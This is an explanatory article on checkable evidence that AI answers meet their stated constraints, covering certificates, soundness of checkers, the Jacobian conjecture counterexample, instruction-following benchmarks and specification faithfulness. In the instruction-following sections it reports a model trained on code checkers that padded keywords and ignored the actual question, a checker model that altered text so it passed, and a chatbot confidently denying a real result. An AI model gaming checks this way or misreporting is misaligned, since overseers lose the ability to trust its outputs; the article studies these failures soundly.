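# Checkable evidence that an AI-generated answer meets its stated constraints

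## What counts as evidence that an answer meets a constraint

Checkable evidence is material that lets someone confirm that an answer meets the constraints in a request, without having to trust whoever or whatever produced it. Constraints are stated conditions, such as a limit of 200 words or a particular molecular formula. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, answer such requests fluently and often correctly. But an answer can meet every constraint and still give the reader no way to tell. This is implicit compliance, and the reader can't distinguish it from an unnoticed error.

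The worry that a program's answer may be wrong without the user noticing is older than AI. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) complains that someone who runs an ordinary program is "at the mercy of the program". The remedy is to ask for something extra with the answer that makes mistakes visible. The paper traces this remedy back to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra, which describes a partial check on multiplication. Language models increase the need for such checks, because nobody has proved that a language model computes what its users want, and its mistakes tend to be as well written as its correct answers.

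### The checker and its verdict

A checker is a program, a model or a person that examines a request $x$, an answer $y$ and evidence $e$, then returns a verdict $V(x, y, e)$, either accept or reject. The evidence can be empty. For example, a program that counts the words in a summary needs only the word limit and the summary. Many papers call the checker a verifier and the producer of the answer a prover.

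Now write $R(x, y)$ for the fact that $y$ really does meet the constraint in $x$. The checker is sound if

$$V(x, y, e) = \text{accept} \;\Rightarrow\; R(x, y) \quad \text{for every } e,$$

and complete if

$$R(x, y) \;\Rightarrow\; V(x, y, e) = \text{accept} \quad \text{for some } e.$$

A checker that makes random choices is sound if the probability that it accepts a wrong answer is at most a stated small value, no matter what evidence comes with the answer.

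The words "for every $e$" matter most because they require a sound checker to reject wrong answers even when the producer is honestly mistaken or training has made it persuasive at the expense of accuracy. Soundness and completeness are each of little use alone, since a checker can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. If a sound checker accepts an answer, the answer is correct. If it rejects one, McConnell and colleagues point out that either the answer is wrong or only the evidence for it is. A checker should reject even a correct answer if its justification is botched.

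The claim that a checker is sound needs its own justification. The trusted base is everything that must be right for an acceptance to count as evidence: the checker, the precise version of the constraint that it tests (the specification), the input data and any assumptions. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) divides the work of justifying a checker into two proofs. One shows that the program tests the intended condition, and the other shows that this condition implies that the answer is correct. *LLM2Cert* (2026) divides the work similarly for mathematical objects that a language model proposes. Its general proofs that the conditions imply the desired property are in Lean, a proof assistant (software in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step of a formal proof). For each candidate, either Lean or an automatic logic solver then establishes that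 the candidate meets the conditions. The trusted base excludes the language model but includes the solver wherever nothing else checks its result.

Designs differ in how much they leave inside the trusted base. *ModelEquivBench* (2026), a benchmark for optimization models written by language models, has a strict checker, which receives the model and the proposed evidence and recomputes the required equations and inequalities in exact fractions. It does not rely on a solver's status message, text from a language model or a stored verdict. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) offers a weaker guarantee. Its Lean proof shows that a gate lets text through only when the total weight of contradicted claims is below a threshold. An unproved language-inference component judges whether the retrieved documents contradict a claim, and the theorem would still hold if that component were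 wrong about every document. The paper acknowledges this limit, and it applies to other systems too, since a formal proof covers only the statement it proves.

### Five things a response can offer

Suppose the request is "Is 8,051 a prime number?" The correct answer is no.

When an answer is just "no", any compliance with the constraint is implicit. The reader has to redo the work to confirm it, so the response gives them only a guess to test.

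"No, and I have checked this carefully" adds a claim that a check took place. A model can make the same claim after a wrong answer, whether or not it checked anything, so the claim is not evidence about the number. A checker that accepts answers because of this claim will accept some wrong answers too, which makes it unsound.

If a model is asked whether $8{,}051$ is prime, the answer "No, because $8{,}051 = 83 \times 97$" includes a certificate, which is extra data that makes the answer easier to check than to work out afresh. The reader can check it with one multiplication, without knowing how the model found the factors or whether its method works in general. Certifying algorithms are based on this idea and routinely produce such data.

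If the request had been "Give a factor of 8,051 other than 1 and itself", the reply "83" would need no further evidence, because the reader can divide and see that no remainder is left. The same factor would be a certificate if the request had been a yes-or-no question about whether such a factor exists. People who want checkable answers can often get them by asking for the factor instead of the yes or no.

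Some claims cannot be established by exhibiting a single object. For example, no list of examples covers every case of the claim that $n^2 + n$ is even for every whole number $n$. For such claims, a response can supply a formal proof, which is a derivation in a language that a proof assistant can read. Strictly, this is also a certificate, with the proof as $e$ and the proof assistant's kernel as $V$. It differs from other certificates because the same kernel can check a proof of any theorem that its language can express, so the checker does not change with the question. The reader still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the request.

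A factorization or a formal proof is evidence that an answer meets its constraint, and an answer that can be tested directly is its own evidence. A bare answer that can't be tested directly is not evidence, and neither is an assurance that the answer meets the constraint.

A fluent explanation is harder to classify as evidence, and it is what language models supply most readily. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, review several reasons for caution, including that an explanation need not describe how the model reached its answer. In one set of fact-checking experiments they cite, explanations from language models made people faster but also led them to accept convincingly wrong answers. Having a second language model check the explanation does not restore the guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (2026) observes that a model acting as checker may reject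 sound arguments and miss flawed ones when the subject is near the limit of its competence, so it can fail at both completeness and soundness.

Zhang and colleagues propose that a passed check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, however the model answers. This criterion seems right. It excludes reading an explanation and finding it plausible, because the chance that a false claim would fail that test is unknown. In their example of a check that meets the criterion, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer breaks the claim into $J$ separate requirements (for example, two particular sessions share a speaker and must not overlap), draws one at random and checks it against the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, the draw exposes it with probability at least $1/J$, whatever the model writes.

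A check can meet the criterion and still provide little evidence. Suppose a bad schedule violates one of 20 requirements. Under the paper's rule, each passed random check multiplies the accumulated evidence by $20/19$, and an organizer who tolerates a 5% chance of accepting a bad schedule must continue until the product reaches 20. That takes 59 passed checks, while checking every requirement takes 20. An organizer who sometimes misreads the records needs even more than 59. Random checks are more useful when each one has a good chance of catching an error. Freivalds' test of a matrix product, which the paper also uses, multiplies both sides by a random vector and catches a wrong product at least half the time, so a wrong product has at most about a 3% chance of passing five tests.

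Explanations can still be useful because they may contain a factorization, a citation or an intermediate step that a reader can test. The tested part is then evidence, and the prose around it helps the reader find what to test.

### A worked example: the Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 a language model helped settle the Jacobian conjecture, a famous mathematical question about polynomial maps, with an answer that fits on three lines. These maps use polynomials to take $n$ complex numbers to $n$ complex numbers. The partial derivatives of such a map form a square table, the Jacobian matrix, whose determinant measures how the map stretches space near a given point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map is invertible near that point. If the whole map has a polynomial inverse, the determinant must be the same non-zero number everywhere. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether the converse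 is true. The conjecture is that every polynomial map whose determinant is a non-zero constant has a polynomial inverse.

A counterexample therefore has to meet two constraints. Its determinant must be a non-zero constant, and it must not be invertible. On July 19, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced one that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces his social media post, which gives the map in full. With $(a, b, c)$ for the three inputs, the outputs are

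$$F_1 = (1+ab)^3 c + b^2(1+ab)(4+3ab),$$
$$F_2 = b + 3a(1+ab)^2 c + 3ab^2(4+3ab),$$
$$F_3 = 2a - 3a^2 b - a^3 c.$$

Non-invertibility is the easier constraint to check. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, lists three points that the map sends to the same place, and two of them are enough. At $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ every term with a factor of $a$ or $b$ vanishes, which leaves $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. At $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ the product $ab$ is $-\tfrac32$, so $1+ab$ and $4+3ab$ both equal $-\tfrac12$, and

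$$F_1 = -\tfrac18 \cdot \tfrac{13}{2} + \tfrac94 \cdot \tfrac14 = -\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14,$$
$$F_2 = -\tfrac32 + \tfrac{39}{8} - \tfrac{27}{8} = 0,$$
$$F_3 = 2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0.$$

Both points map to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. An inverse would have to send that point back to both of them, which no function can do. The pair is a witness, meaning an object whose existence settles the claim.

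The claim that the determinant is $-2$ covers every point, so calculating it at one point cannot establish the claim. The calculation is quick at the origin and gives $-2$, but getting the same value at a thousand more points would not settle the matter. Tao notes that the determinant of a degree-seven map in three variables could have degree as high as 18. A polynomial of degree at most 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, so for any 1,329 points there is a non-constant one that equals $-2$ at all of them. The samples alone therefore prove nothing about other points. They are useful only together with a theorem that limits how often a non-zero polynomial of known degree can vanish, and even then random samples leave some chance of error.

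An algebraic identity leaves none. Put $u = 1+ab$ and $g = 2 - 3ab - a^2c$. Factorizations that Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, gives for the map's components let one write it, wherever $a \neq 0$, as

$$F = \left( \frac{u + u^2 - gu^3}{a^2},\; \frac{2 + 4u - 3gu^2}{a},\; ag \right).$$

Changing variables from $(a, b, c)$ to $(a, u, g)$ contributes a determinant of $-a^3$. The determinant of $F$ in the new variables is $1/a^3$ times the sum of these three lines:

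$$-3gu^2 - 2gu^3 + 3g^2u^4$$
$$-8u - 8u^2 + 12gu^2 + 20gu^3 - 12g^2u^4$$
$$2 + 8u + 8u^2 - 9gu^2 - 18gu^3 + 9g^2u^4$$

Everything cancels except the 2, so the full determinant is $(2/a^3)(-a^3) = -2$ when $a \neq 0$. Since the determinant is a polynomial, and therefore continuous, it is also $-2$ when $a = 0$.

### Finding the map and checking it

That check takes a patient reader perhaps half an hour with a pencil. A computer does it at once, and the blog post *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short Mathematica code for it. The search was much harder. Mathematicians had been looking at the problem since 1939, and Tao explains that trying polynomials at random was unlikely to work because 1,329 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Alpöge posted thanks to Fable for working during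 the World Cup final, so the successful search may have taken only hours. Checking still took far less work. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that a check in Lean already existed when he woke the next morning.

Certificates are worth asking for because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. A reader who could never have found the map can still confirm it without judging how reliable Fable is.

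Testimony was much less reliable that week. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blogger describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the discovery, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before its refutation. Claude replied that the premise was mistaken and that nobody had found a counterexample. The reply was courteous and well organized but false, which anyone with the three polynomials and the two points could confirm without deciding which source to believe.

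Readers who don't want to rely on their own algebra can consult *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an independent verification in Isabelle, another proof assistant. The paper defines polynomials as formal expressions, defines differentiation on those expressions, and proves that the result agrees with the ordinary complex derivative. Isabelle then confirms that the determinant is $-2$ at every point, that the three points map to the same point, and that no polynomial inverse exists. The proof also extends the counterexample to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. It does not cover two dimensions, where the conjecture is still open.

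Ramos and colleagues state in their Archive of Formal Proofs entry that AI helped them write the proof. This does not weaken the result, since Isabelle checked the final version and its kernel applies the same rules to any proof, whoever wrote it. A reader who relies on the entry still has to trust Isabelle and read a few definitions. For instance, the definition of "polynomially invertible" requires a second polynomial map that undoes the first in both directions, which is what the conjecture means by an inverse.

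The evidence did not at first show why the map worked. Akhil Mathew, the University of Chicago mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one can check that the map is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Within days there was a geometric explanation, which Gao credits to the mathematician David Speyer. In it, the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve. Several tangent lines pass through a typical point of the plane, which is why several inputs share an output. When this explanation arrived, the question of whether the map was a counterexample had been settled for most of a week.

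## Turning a stated requirement into a test

The two constraints on a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture were already in mathematical form when Keller posed the problem. Ordinary requests are vaguer. "Write a friendly summary of this report in about 200 words, and mention the budget" contains at least four constraints, and someone has to separate them and decide what each one means before anyone can test them.

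Length is the easiest constraint to test, because a program can count words once someone has decided how much leeway "about" allows and whether the title counts. If a summary must cover the budget, a program can just as easily search for the word "budget", but it would accept "this summary leaves out the budget" and reject a summary that discusses the spending plan in detail without using the word. A reader, or a model standing in for one, has to judge whether the tone is friendly and the summary is fair. Whether code can check a constraint therefore depends partly on how much of the original meaning the test writer is willing to give up.

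### Instructions that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the benchmark that made code-checked instructions popular. Its 541 prompts contain 25 kinds of instruction that a short program can check, such as a minimum word count, a required keyword, output in JSON (a standard notation for structured data) or a ban on commas. GPT-4, the stronger of the two models tested, followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts.

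Even these instructions have edge cases. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts that line in bold, it surrounds the line with asterisks, and a program that checks for the exact ending rejects a compliant email. Zhou and colleagues therefore score each response twice. The strict check examines the response as written. The loose check also tries versions without the asterisks, the first line or the last line, in every combination, and accepts the response if any version passes. It accepts the bold postscript, but it also accepts some responses that break the constraint. For example, if a request allows 100 words and a 103-word answer opens with the line "Sure, here it is:", the answer passes because 99 words remain without that line.

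In 2025 GPT-5 scored 95.9% on IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) argues that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction. The paper's successor benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new kinds, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and a Python checker for each. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

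Scores have risen a lot since. In November 2026 Grok 4.3 led *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by the independent company Artificial Analysis, with 83.3%, which still leaves about one failure in six. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, had written earlier that year that the benchmark was not yet saturated. Five weeks later, in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its overall index because it no longer separated the best models well enough. Ai2 also observed that the IFBench rankings did not follow general capability. Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of the overall index at the time of Ai2's report, yet the leading Claude models scored between 54% and 59% on IFBench.

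Training a model to pass such checkers shows what they fail to test. Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model whenever its output passed. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One prompt in the paper is a word problem about a flower shop's profits that also requires at least 972 words, certain keywords and highlighted phrases. No checker tested the most important constraint, that the reply should answer the question, and the trained model repeated the keywords in bold and ignored the problem.

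One remedy is to add a model that judges what code can't. When Pyatkin and colleagues also rewarded general quality, the AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell back to 30. *VerIF* (2025), another training method, combines code checks with a model judge. Removing the code checks lowered its IFEval score from 84.5% to 76.2%. Removing the judge lowered it to 74.7%, and lowered the score on CFBench, a benchmark with more varied constraints, from 72% to 59%.

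### Building the checkers automatically

Each constraint must be assigned either to code or to a judge. In *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, people make this choice. Scripts check exact values and keywords, while a judging agent inspects matters such as programming style. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), Su, Xu and colleagues have a language model choose. Their system, NSVIF, takes any instruction and output and builds the checkers itself.

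A case from VIFBench, the benchmark they built to test it, shows how this works. The instruction asks for a text about the benefits of agile project management, in a pessimistic tone, with ten given keywords and around 540 words, give or take 10. NSVIF first has a language model list the constraints and write a logical formula that relates them. Here all four must hold:

$$c_{\text{topic}} \land c_{\text{tone}} \land c_{\text{keywords}} \land c_{\text{length}}$$

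An instruction with an alternative or a condition would need an "or" or an "if" in the formula.

The model then classifies each constraint. It writes Python programs to check the keywords and the length, and yes-or-no questions about the topic and the tone for a language model to answer. If a program crashes, the model gets three attempts by default to repair it before NSVIF asks a model instead. Finally, Z3, a solver for logical formulas, combines the verdicts.

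The output in this case is suitably gloomy, stays on topic and contains all ten keywords, but it is only 239 words long. The length constraint is therefore false, which makes the formula false. When NSVIF rejects an output for a reason like this, its explanation includes the program that found the violation, so a user can read or rerun the program.

VIFBench has 820 cases, of which 391 comply with their instructions and 429 do not. The usual score is F1, which balances the share of accepted outputs that comply against the share of compliant outputs that the checker accepts. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, Su and colleagues obtained these results:

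| Checker | F1 | Wrong outputs accepted (of 429) | Correct outputs rejected (of 391) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as judge, simple prompt | 69.1% | 347 | 2 |
| Model as judge, optimized step-by-step prompt | 67.1% | 41 | 173 |
| Three judging roles that debate | 78.9% | 117 | 60 |
| NSVIF with a judge in place of code | 84.0% | 81 | 49 |
| NSVIF | 94.8% | 23 | 18 |

False acceptances make up 42.3% of all 820 cases with the simple judge and 2.8% with NSVIF. The share of wrong outputs accepted is more informative, and it falls from 81% to 5%. F1 makes the simple judge look better than it is, because a checker that accepted everything would score 64.6%.

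The comparison somewhat overstates NSVIF's advantage. The simple judge produced about seven tokens per case (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write), too few to count 540 words. The debating judges are a fairer comparison. Su and colleagues also made the wrong outputs by leaving out a constraint that code can check, so the benchmark hardly tests whether NSVIF would detect a text whose only fault is its tone. NSVIF also needs far more computation, reading about 159,000 tokens per case, compared with about 1,000 for the simple judge.

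All 23 of NSVIF's false acceptances came from copying errors. GPT-4.1 has to write the output into each checking program, and in these cases it altered the text into a version that complied, so the program passed it. This looks fixable, since ordinary software can insert the text unchanged, but the current system relies on the model to copy accurately. In 12 of the 18 false rejections, the model misjudged a constraint such as tone or topic, which is harder to fix.

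With GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, NSVIF's F1 was 37.3%, while the same model scored 66.6% as a simple judge. It found all the constraints in 734 of the 820 instructions, but it misclassified at least one in 508. For example, it classified the topic requirement as one that code could check and wrote a program that looked for the word "education". Such a program rejects texts that discuss schools and teaching without using the word.

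F1 understates this result for someone who mainly cares about soundness. The published precision and recall imply that NSVIF with GPT-4o-mini accepted about 28 of the 429 wrong outputs, while the simple judge accepted about 360. But NSVIF also rejected three-quarters of the correct outputs. A user who can easily ask for another answer might still prefer NSVIF.

### Errors in checkers that people write

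Rule-based checkers tend to err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checkers that supply rewards in training, reports error rates for programs that compare a model's answer with a reference answer. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers these programs accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general-science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, most often with a difference in language, format or notation. One checker errs the other way, accepting answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more.

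A faulty checker is easy to mistake for a faulty model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive old software, reports 28 defects in its own checkers. All but one were first blamed on the model.

Before relying on a test suite, it is possible to check whether it accepts broken programs and whether it demands anything the task didn't ask for. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports both checks. The researchers wrote sixteen deliberately broken programs, and the suite caught fifteen. The one it missed sorts the caller's own list instead of a copy. One test was meant to catch this, but its list was already in order, so sorting it changed nothing. The researchers also traced each test to a sentence in the task description, to find tests that demanded something nobody had asked for.

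Another way to test a checker is to compare its verdicts with human labels. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), a benchmark that puts up to 20 instructions in one prompt, audited 19 checkers this way, and 18 agreed with the human labels on every response sampled. But the samples had only 15 to 31 responses, and a checker that is wrong one time in ten has about a 20% chance of judging 15 responses without a mistake.

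### Faithful and unfaithful specifications

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and writes the specification that the output must be in order. For an output $b_1, \dots, b_m$ this means

$$b_i \le b_{i+1} \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } m-1.$$

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that no neighbouring numbers in the output are in the wrong order. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no neighbouring numbers. A proof assistant would accept a formal proof that the program meets the specification, but the specification is wrong because it omits the requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

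Some repairs don't go far enough. If the output must also have the same length as the input, a program can return a list of zeros. If it must also contain the same values, a program can turn $[2, 1, 2]$ into $[1, 1, 2]$, which has the right length, the right values and the right order. What the user wants is for the output to be a permutation of the input $a_1, \dots, a_n$, so that every value occurs equally often in both:

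$$\#\{i : b_i = v\} = \#\{i : a_i = v\} \quad \text{for every } v.$$

Together with the ordering condition, this allows exactly one output for each input, so no wrong list can pass. The two conditions don't limit how long the program may take or forbid it from rearranging the caller's own list, which the sixteenth broken program did.

The first specification was too weak, so it let wrong programs pass. A specification can also be too strong and exclude programs the user would have accepted. Autoformalization, in which a model translates mathematical statements into a formal language, carries the same risk. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so $0 - 1$ is $0$. Translating the true statement $n - 1 + 1 = n$ without accounting for this can make it false for $n = 0$.

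No formal proof can show that a specification matches a requirement written in English, because the requirement is not stated in logic. People can only gather evidence that the two match, by comparing the specification with another one, testing it on examples or reading it carefully.

### How often models write faithful specifications

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests a model's specification by comparing it with one written by a person. For each of 161 programming problems, the model writes a Lean specification from an English description, then has to prove it equivalent to the human-written one, which was hidden while the model wrote its own. The model must also write a program and prove that the program meets the human-written specification. People wrote these specifications because machine-written ones in an earlier benchmark sometimes accepted programs that always return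 zero. Each took about 25 minutes to write and another 15 to review. The best systems at the time completed only one of the 161 problems.

A year later, in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave CLEVER to three agents that could run Lean and search its library. Under the benchmark's own rules, the agents completed up to 59 problems. Over three rounds of prompts, the agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote specifications that appear valid for 159 problems (98.8%), but it could prove that its specification matched the human reference for only 67.

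Most of the gap comes from faults in the references. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 human-written specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. So even people who wrote specifications carefully and reviewed each other's work got about half of them wrong, at least by a strict reading. The 98.8% also deserves some caution, because the agents themselves judged whether a specification was a fair reading of the English, and the researchers then inspected the leading agent's work for evident errors.

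Even on the 80 problems where the reference was sound, the Claude agent produced a valid specification for 78 but matched the reference on 65. English descriptions often leave something open, such as what a program should do with an input outside the intended range, and two careful readers can interpret it differently. When Sosso and colleagues asked for every admissible reading of the problems that had not yet matched, they got 290 candidate specifications, of which 15 matched a reference.

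Two specifications can also be logically equivalent merely because each contains a contradiction, so no program satisfies either. A model that turns a description into a specification no program can satisfy therefore gets full marks if the human reference is impossible to satisfy too.

*VERINA* (2025), a similar benchmark, criticizes CLEVER for depending on a sound and complete reference. According to Sosso and colleagues, VERINA first tries an automatic prover, which rarely settles whether a specification is too weak or too strong, and otherwise relies on tests. These check whether the specification accepts a wrong output, which would make it too weak, or rejects a correct one, which would make it too strong. The input $[2, 1]$ with an empty output would expose the weak sorting specification, but only if someone thought to test it. When other researchers ran randomized tests on CLEVER's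 specifications, they flagged 18 problems as defective, far fewer than the audit found.

A company that checks its chatbot's answers has no reference translation into logic for each new sentence. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service that compares several translations instead. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) explains that the service turns a policy document into logical rules, which the customer can review. Several language models then translate each chatbot answer into the same logic. If their translations are not equivalent, the service returns "ambiguous" with two possible readings. If they agree, a solver tests the answer against the rules. In one example, a chatbot has told a customer that $30,000 down on a $350,000 house qualifies for a conventional mortgage. The solver calculates that the down payment is 8.57% of the price, finds a rule that requires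 20%, and reports the answer as invalid along with the rule.

According to AWS, more than 99% of the answers that the service marked as valid in one benchmark were valid. This figure measures soundness, not how many valid answers the service failed to confirm. Comparing the output of several translators is good at exposing random slips, but models with similar training may misread a sentence in the same way and agree on the mistake.

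### Constraints that conflict or bend

Some requests are impossible to satisfy. Zhou and colleagues removed illogical prompts from IFEval before using it, and Pyatkin and colleagues kept a list of conflicting constraints to avoid combining them in training. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* analyses 231 pairs of instructions for conflict and counts impossible combinations separately from a model's failures.

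Checking constraints in pairs can miss a conflict. For example, any two of "at most 20 words", "at least three sentences" and "at least ten words in every sentence" are compatible, but all three together require at least 30 words within a limit of 20. A sound checker has to reject every answer to this request, so a system that keeps trying until the checker accepts will never finish. Su and colleagues acknowledge this problem with NSVIF. Its solver does little to help because it combines a yes or no for each constraint and does not reason about the numbers behind them. A solver given the constraints as quantities, with $w$ words and $s$ sentences, could find the contradiction in $w \le 20$, $s \ge 3$ and $w \ge 10s$ before the system wrote an answer.

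Other combinations of constraints can be met, but only by ruining the answer. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a recipe for tiramisu in which no word may appear twice. Many models write a good recipe but break the rule, while models trained on constraint checkers tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. A checker that treats both demands as absolute can't rank these two answers by which the user would prefer.

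NSVIF treats every constraint as absolute. "Around 540 words" is testable only because VIFBench adds a margin of 10. Su and colleagues suggest that a later version could look for the best compromise. It might give each preference $i$ a weight $w_i$ and a score $s_i(y)$ for how well the answer $y$ satisfies it, then maximize $\sum_i w_i s_i(y)$ among the answers that meet the firm constraints. They point out that the hard part is deciding automatically what to maximize. Showing that an answer is the best compromise would also take a different kind of evidence, because its total is easy to compute but doesn't rule out another answer with a higher total.

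### One answer and the model that wrote it

A benchmark score is evidence about a model, but only weak evidence about whether a particular answer complies. The score may not carry over to slightly different requests. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a set of ten similar prompts around each IFEval prompt by rewording it, changing its numbers or adding an unrelated constraint. A model gets credit for a set only if it passes all ten. GPT-5, the most reliable model they tested, fell from its ordinary score of 95.9% to about 78%, a relative drop of 18.3%. If it had failed each prompt independently 4.1% of the time, it would have passed only about 66% of the sets, so its failures seem to cluster in certain requests.

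Constrained decoding aims to make violations impossible. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a list of probabilities. Constrained decoding removes every token that would make the constraint impossible to meet, and the model chooses from the rest. In JSON, for instance, a comma can't come directly after an opening brace, so the software removes the comma from the options there. Some tools also handle constraints other than data formats. Su and colleagues mention LMQL, a query language in which users can set a word count or the last token.

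With constrained decoding, every output has the required form if the software is correct and the text doesn't run into a length limit. The content can still be wrong. For example, a reply that gives Lyon as the capital of France can be valid JSON. Formatting restrictions may also weaken a model's reasoning, according to research cited by Pyatkin and colleagues. Someone who receives only the finished text can't tell that constrained decoding took place, but they don't need to know if they can run a format checker on the text.

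When a model runs without such restrictions, *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) calculates how likely the model is to comply. For a given prompt, the model assigns a probability $\mu(s)$ to each possible output $s$, and $P$ is the total probability of the outputs that meet the constraint. There are far too many outputs to list, so BEAVER finds a lower and an upper bound for $P$. These bounds are mathematically guaranteed, unlike an estimate from a sample.

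The method requires prefix-closed constraints, meaning that once a text breaks one, adding more text cannot fix it. An example is "at most 200 words". The constraint "must be a date in the form 2024-10-15" is not prefix-closed, because "2024" alone fails it but could still become a valid date. Testing whether the text so far can still be completed correctly solves this problem.

BEAVER keeps a list of compliant beginnings, some finished and some not. At each step it takes the most probable unfinished beginning, runs the model once to get the probabilities of the next token, and keeps only the extensions that comply. At any time,

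$$\sum_{s \,\in\, \text{finished}} \mu(s) \;\le\; P \;\le\; \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{finished}} \mu(s) + \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{unfinished}} \mu(s).$$

The lower bound holds because every finished text on the list complies. The upper bound holds because any other compliant output must continue one of the unfinished beginnings, and the total probability of a beginning's continuations can't exceed the probability of the beginning.

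In the paper's toy example, a model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens writes computer commands under a constraint that forbids deleting files, changing permissions and opening the password file. The probability $P$ that a command meets the constraint could at first be anything from 0 to 1. The first run of the model shows that forbidden opening tokens have a total probability of 0.1, so the upper bound falls to 0.9. After ten runs, $P$ must lie between 0.7 and 0.8. Ordinary sampling does worse because it keeps drawing the same likely commands. Ten samples take 34 runs and yield only four different commands, which narrows $P$ to between 0.448 and 0.93.

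BEAVER also gives tighter bounds than sampling on real models. On 100 mathematical word problems, with at most 100 runs for each, it bounded Qwen2.5-14B's average probability of answering correctly between 39.5% and 43.9%. Sampling gave a range from 35.6% to 70.4%. Suresh and colleagues also tested code completion with prompts designed to elicit insecure code. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, BEAVER showed that the chance of secure code was below 90% on 86 of 204 prompts, while sampling could show this for only two. "Secure" here means that a detector found no known insecure pattern, so the bounds reflect real security only as well as the detector does.

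Each bound applies to one prompt and one way of sampling from the model, and the outputs in these experiments had at most 32 tokens. If someone already has an output and a program can check it, it is better to run the check. A bound is more useful for deciding whether to let a model act without a check on each output. In the toy example, the upper bound of 0.8 means that at least one command in five would break the rules, which is a good reason not to run the commands without reading them first.

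## Certificates for existence, optimality and impossibility

Confirming that a schedule is the cheapest, or that no schedule is possible, requires ruling out every alternative, so testing a single schedule isn't enough. Certifying algorithms are designed for such cases and return a certificate with each answer. A second, simpler program then checks the answer and the certificate against the input.

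### Seating guests who have quarrelled

A host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled share a table. The guests and quarrels form a graph, with a point for each guest and a line for each quarrel. The host can seat everyone this way exactly when two colours are enough to colour the points so that every line joins points of different colours.

If the answer is yes, the certificate is the seating plan. The checker goes through the list of quarrels once and confirms that each pair sits apart.

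If the guests can't be split between two tables without seating together two people who have quarrelled, the certificate is a ring of quarrels among an odd number of guests. Suppose Ana has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Cem, Cem with Dina, Dina with Eli, and Eli with Ana. Guests have to alternate between the tables around the ring, which puts Ana, Cem and Eli together, but Eli and Ana have quarrelled. The checker only has to find these five quarrels in the list, even if there are hundreds of other guests.

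A program can always produce one of the two certificates. It seats one guest, puts everyone that guest has quarrelled with at the other table, and does the same for each newly seated guest, starting again with anyone it hasn't reached. If it finds that two guests at the same table have quarrelled, it traces each of them back through the quarrels that led to their seating until the two trails meet. The trails are either both even or both odd in length, so adding the quarrel between the two guests makes an odd ring.

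*GraphTrials* (2024), which proposes drawings as certificates, defines certifying algorithms by a checker like $V(x, y, e)$ that must also be quick and have a simple proof of soundness. The paper acknowledges that "quick" and "simple" are vague, but without these requirements the checker could just run the original program again, and every program would count as certifying.

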